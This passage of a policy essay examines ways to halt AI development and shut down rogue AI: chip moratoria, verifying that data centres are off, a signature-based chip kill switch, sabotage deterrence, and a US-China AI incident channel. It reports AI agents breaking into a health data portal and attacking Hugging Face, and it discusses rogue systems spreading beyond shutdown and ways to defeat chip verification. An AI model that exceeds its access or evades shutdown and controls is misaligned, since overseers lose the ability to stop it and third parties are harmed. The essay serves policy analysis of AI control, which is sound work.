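The other plan is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories make them, and these are expensive, fragile and hard to hide, so rival states could easily check that production had stopped. The plan cites forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If the two-year forecast was right, most of that growth has already happened.

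Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research into better algorithms. That seems optimistic, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, and existing chips can already run very capable models.

Most of the plans examined for a coordinated halt, including earlier proposals, depend on restricting open release, so a halt conflicts directly with the case for open weights. It would also need the cooperation of China, where most of the leading open developers are based.

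Barnett and colleagues think a system confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward to shut down in an emergency. If it has spread to personal computers, they don't know whether anyone could shut it down. They suggest making it harder for a system to spread, for example by having cloud companies, financial services and online job sites check that their customers are real people. Every country with a large cloud industry would have to require these checks, because a rogue system could rent servers wherever the checks were weakest. They also suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems.

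### How could a country prove that a data centre is off?

Governments that agreed to a halt would want proof that the others had complied. Scher and Thiergart assume the most likely cheat is a state with plenty of money and expertise. They would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because chips come from a narrow supply chain and a hidden site may be hard to detect. The inspectors and cameras described earlier would track the chips at each declared site.

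A chip could also prove roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server gets a reply within two milliseconds of sending a message, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and somebody who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else.

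Once inspectors know where the chips are, it is much easier to check that the chips are off than to check what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that forbidden work will be difficult to identify from a chip's power use if a state is trying to disguise it. A disconnected site, by contrast, uses very little electricity and gives off very little heat. Inspectors could lock the breakers open, seal the generators, and leave meters and cameras behind.

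Meters alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose a closed 100-megawatt site still uses 200 kilowatts for lighting, pumps and security. Two servers running a trillion-weight model would add less than 29 kilowatts, and the operator could hide that by switching off some lights. A meter also can't show whether chips have left the building. A site of this size might have 45,000 chips, and 1% of them could run 28 copies of the model.

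Verifying a shutdown is harder still when AI chips share a site with essential computing. A building that also runs hospital records or card payments can't be switched off completely, so its power use and heat are weak evidence that the AI chips are off, and inspectors would have to check individual racks. The host government would have a good reason to refuse a shutdown, and could use that reason as an excuse if it wanted to cheat. Governments would have to separate the two kinds of computing before a crisis, since moving tens of thousands of chips takes time.

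A halt on AI development might not require switching off every chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still answer questions in text, but couldn't exchange enough data to take part efficiently in a large training run. This would preserve much of AI's everyday usefulness during a halt, but it wouldn't stop a rogue system already running on those chips.

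The number of sites is another problem. According to Scher and Thiergart, a cheating state could combine small data centres for a training run, and each might have as few as 5,000 chips. At the power draw used earlier, such a site would need about 11 megawatts, roughly a ninth as much as the sites that Epoch AI mainly tracks.

They still think governments could verify many kinds of agreement, even fairly soon, if they were determined and let inspectors in. Most methods for making inspections less intrusive still need years of research. It would also help if fewer countries had large numbers of AI chips, because fewer governments would have to take part.

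President Trump may be moving in that direction for other reasons. On 20 November 2026 he said that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carried this out, the US government could switch off more of the world's AI without other countries' agreement, and those countries would depend even more on its decisions.

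### A weekly signature for the world's AI chips

Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* proposes a switch that would work in every country at once. Each industrial AI chip would contain a small secure component that let it run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of the three stopped signing, the chips would stop within a week. Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He would exempt consumer devices, and he would choose this scheme only if making people liable for harm proved too weak.

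Under the operating licences described earlier, a regulator could renew one chip's licence and refuse to renew another's. Buterin's signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could keep an army's data centre running while switching off everyone else's. The disadvantage is that nobody could exempt a hospital's chips either.

His figures are plausible as a goal, but reaching them would take years. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing tenfold every two years, and every new chip has the component from now on, older chips would provide about a tenth of the total after two years, so a pause could cut it by 90%. A 99% cut would be possible after four years. Scher and Thiergart think one kind of secure add-on could be ready for existing chips in under two years, which might shorten the wait. But Barnett and colleagues say controls of this kind still lack working prototypes.

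At the same growth rate, a 90% cut would return the world to the computing power it had two years earlier, and a 99% cut to what it had four years earlier. Either cut would slow development a great deal but leave many chips running. If the world had 20 million AI chips, a 99% cut would leave 200,000. Someone who controlled all of them could still train a frontier model. At 16 chips per copy, they could also run 12,500 copies of a trillion-weight model.

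The pause would do much more to slow a race than to stop a rogue system. Buterin mainly wants to gain time, and a system with a hundredth of the computing power would be easier to fight. But the pause only works if nearly everybody takes part.

China could refuse. Its developers are already moving to Chinese chips, partly because of American export controls. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If chips without the component provided 10% of the world's computing power, a pause could stop at most 90% of it, and the country that owned those chips would then have nearly all the AI computing power still running. An American president would probably not accept a pause on those terms, and a Chinese leader would have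 the same objection if the United States exempted its own military.

Smuggling would be less of a problem than it is for export controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a congressional hearing in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. Under Buterin's scheme, a smuggled chip would stop along with the rest unless somebody had removed or disabled the component. A government with its own chip engineers might be able to do that, or might interfere with the component's clock so that it accepts an old signature.

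The three bodies would be another weakness. If each had a 1% chance a year of failing to sign because of a fault, a cyberattack or a political dispute, the chance of an accidental worldwide pause would be about 3% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to about 0.03%, provided the failures were independent, but a deliberate pause would then need two bodies to agree.

### Deterrence by sabotage

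*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats instead. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Barnett and colleagues' summary, states threaten sabotage to prevent each other from developing destabilising AI capabilities. States would also use export controls and better security to keep advanced chips and weights away from rogue actors.

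A state would start the sabotage covertly, by spying on a rival's AI project and then using insiders or hackers to tamper with its training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants. Physical attacks on data centres would come later, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they would probably be unnecessary. A government that expected rivals to sabotage its project would have less reason to seek a monopoly on very advanced AI.

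Attacking a data center's cooling would probably be more effective than attacking a power plant, because a site with generators can run for days without the grid but not without cooling.

One objection is that a state may not detect a dangerous project in time. Satellites can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training an ordinary chatbot or a system that could take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies to find this out, because AI projects are large and hard to keep secret. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to spying on AI development. But a spy who steals a project's test results may not know how dangerous the finished system will be, since even its developers are often surprised. Intelligence can also be wrong, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about weapons that didn't exist. Hendrycks,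 Schmidt and Wang also recommend more openness and inspections, which would help, but inspections need some of the cooperation that a threat is supposed to replace.

Sabotage could also start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states reduce this danger by making clear in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, and neither could be sure that an attack on its power plants wasn't the start of a larger attack.

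Developers could respond to the threat by spreading training over many smaller data centres, perhaps in several countries. Iraq did something similar after Israel bombed one of its nuclear reactors in 1981, when it went on to pursue nuclear weapons in secret at several sites. The tactics that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would still partly work, because an insider can tamper with a model however many buildings it occupies. Dispersal is also costly for now, and training runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. But a threat to large data centres would give governments a strong reason to improve distributed training.

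Deterrence might discourage an open race between a few very large projects. It is much less useful against a finished model that can run on one or two servers, or against a rogue system that no government controls and no threat of retaliation would deter.

If states routinely used hackers to sabotage each other's AI projects, AI accidents could also become more dangerous. A government whose networks came under attack from foreign AI agents would have to guess whether the attack was accidental or deliberate, and the attacking government could claim either.

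### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have started to address this problem, but so far they have agreed only to talk, not to shut anything down. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI.

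Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline could help if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the US or China. He says it is currently unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. Such an intrusion is realistic, because an OpenAI agent has already broken into an Australian government health data portal.

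But the two governments still have to work out much of the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which reprints a Chinese commentary, adds that they need deadlines for reporting, a list of the information they must share, and consequences for failing to report.

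Officials can't use a hotline to share information that nobody has yet. In July, OpenAI took twelve days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, American officials could truthfully have denied any knowledge of it for most of that time.

Both governments said the next exchange would take place no later than November. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, without saying what they would be. But according to VOA, he has also said that the United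 States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

It is less clear whether the formal dialogue met in November. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led its first session in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides confirmed 27 November for the second, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of the session since. So the leaders talked about AI in November, loosely as promised, but there is no public evidence that officials settled how the incident channel would work.

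Neither government has publicly proposed a joint shutdown or inspections of each other's data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A working hotline would achieve much less than a treaty, but it would let officials in one country ask those in the other to switch off a particular machine.
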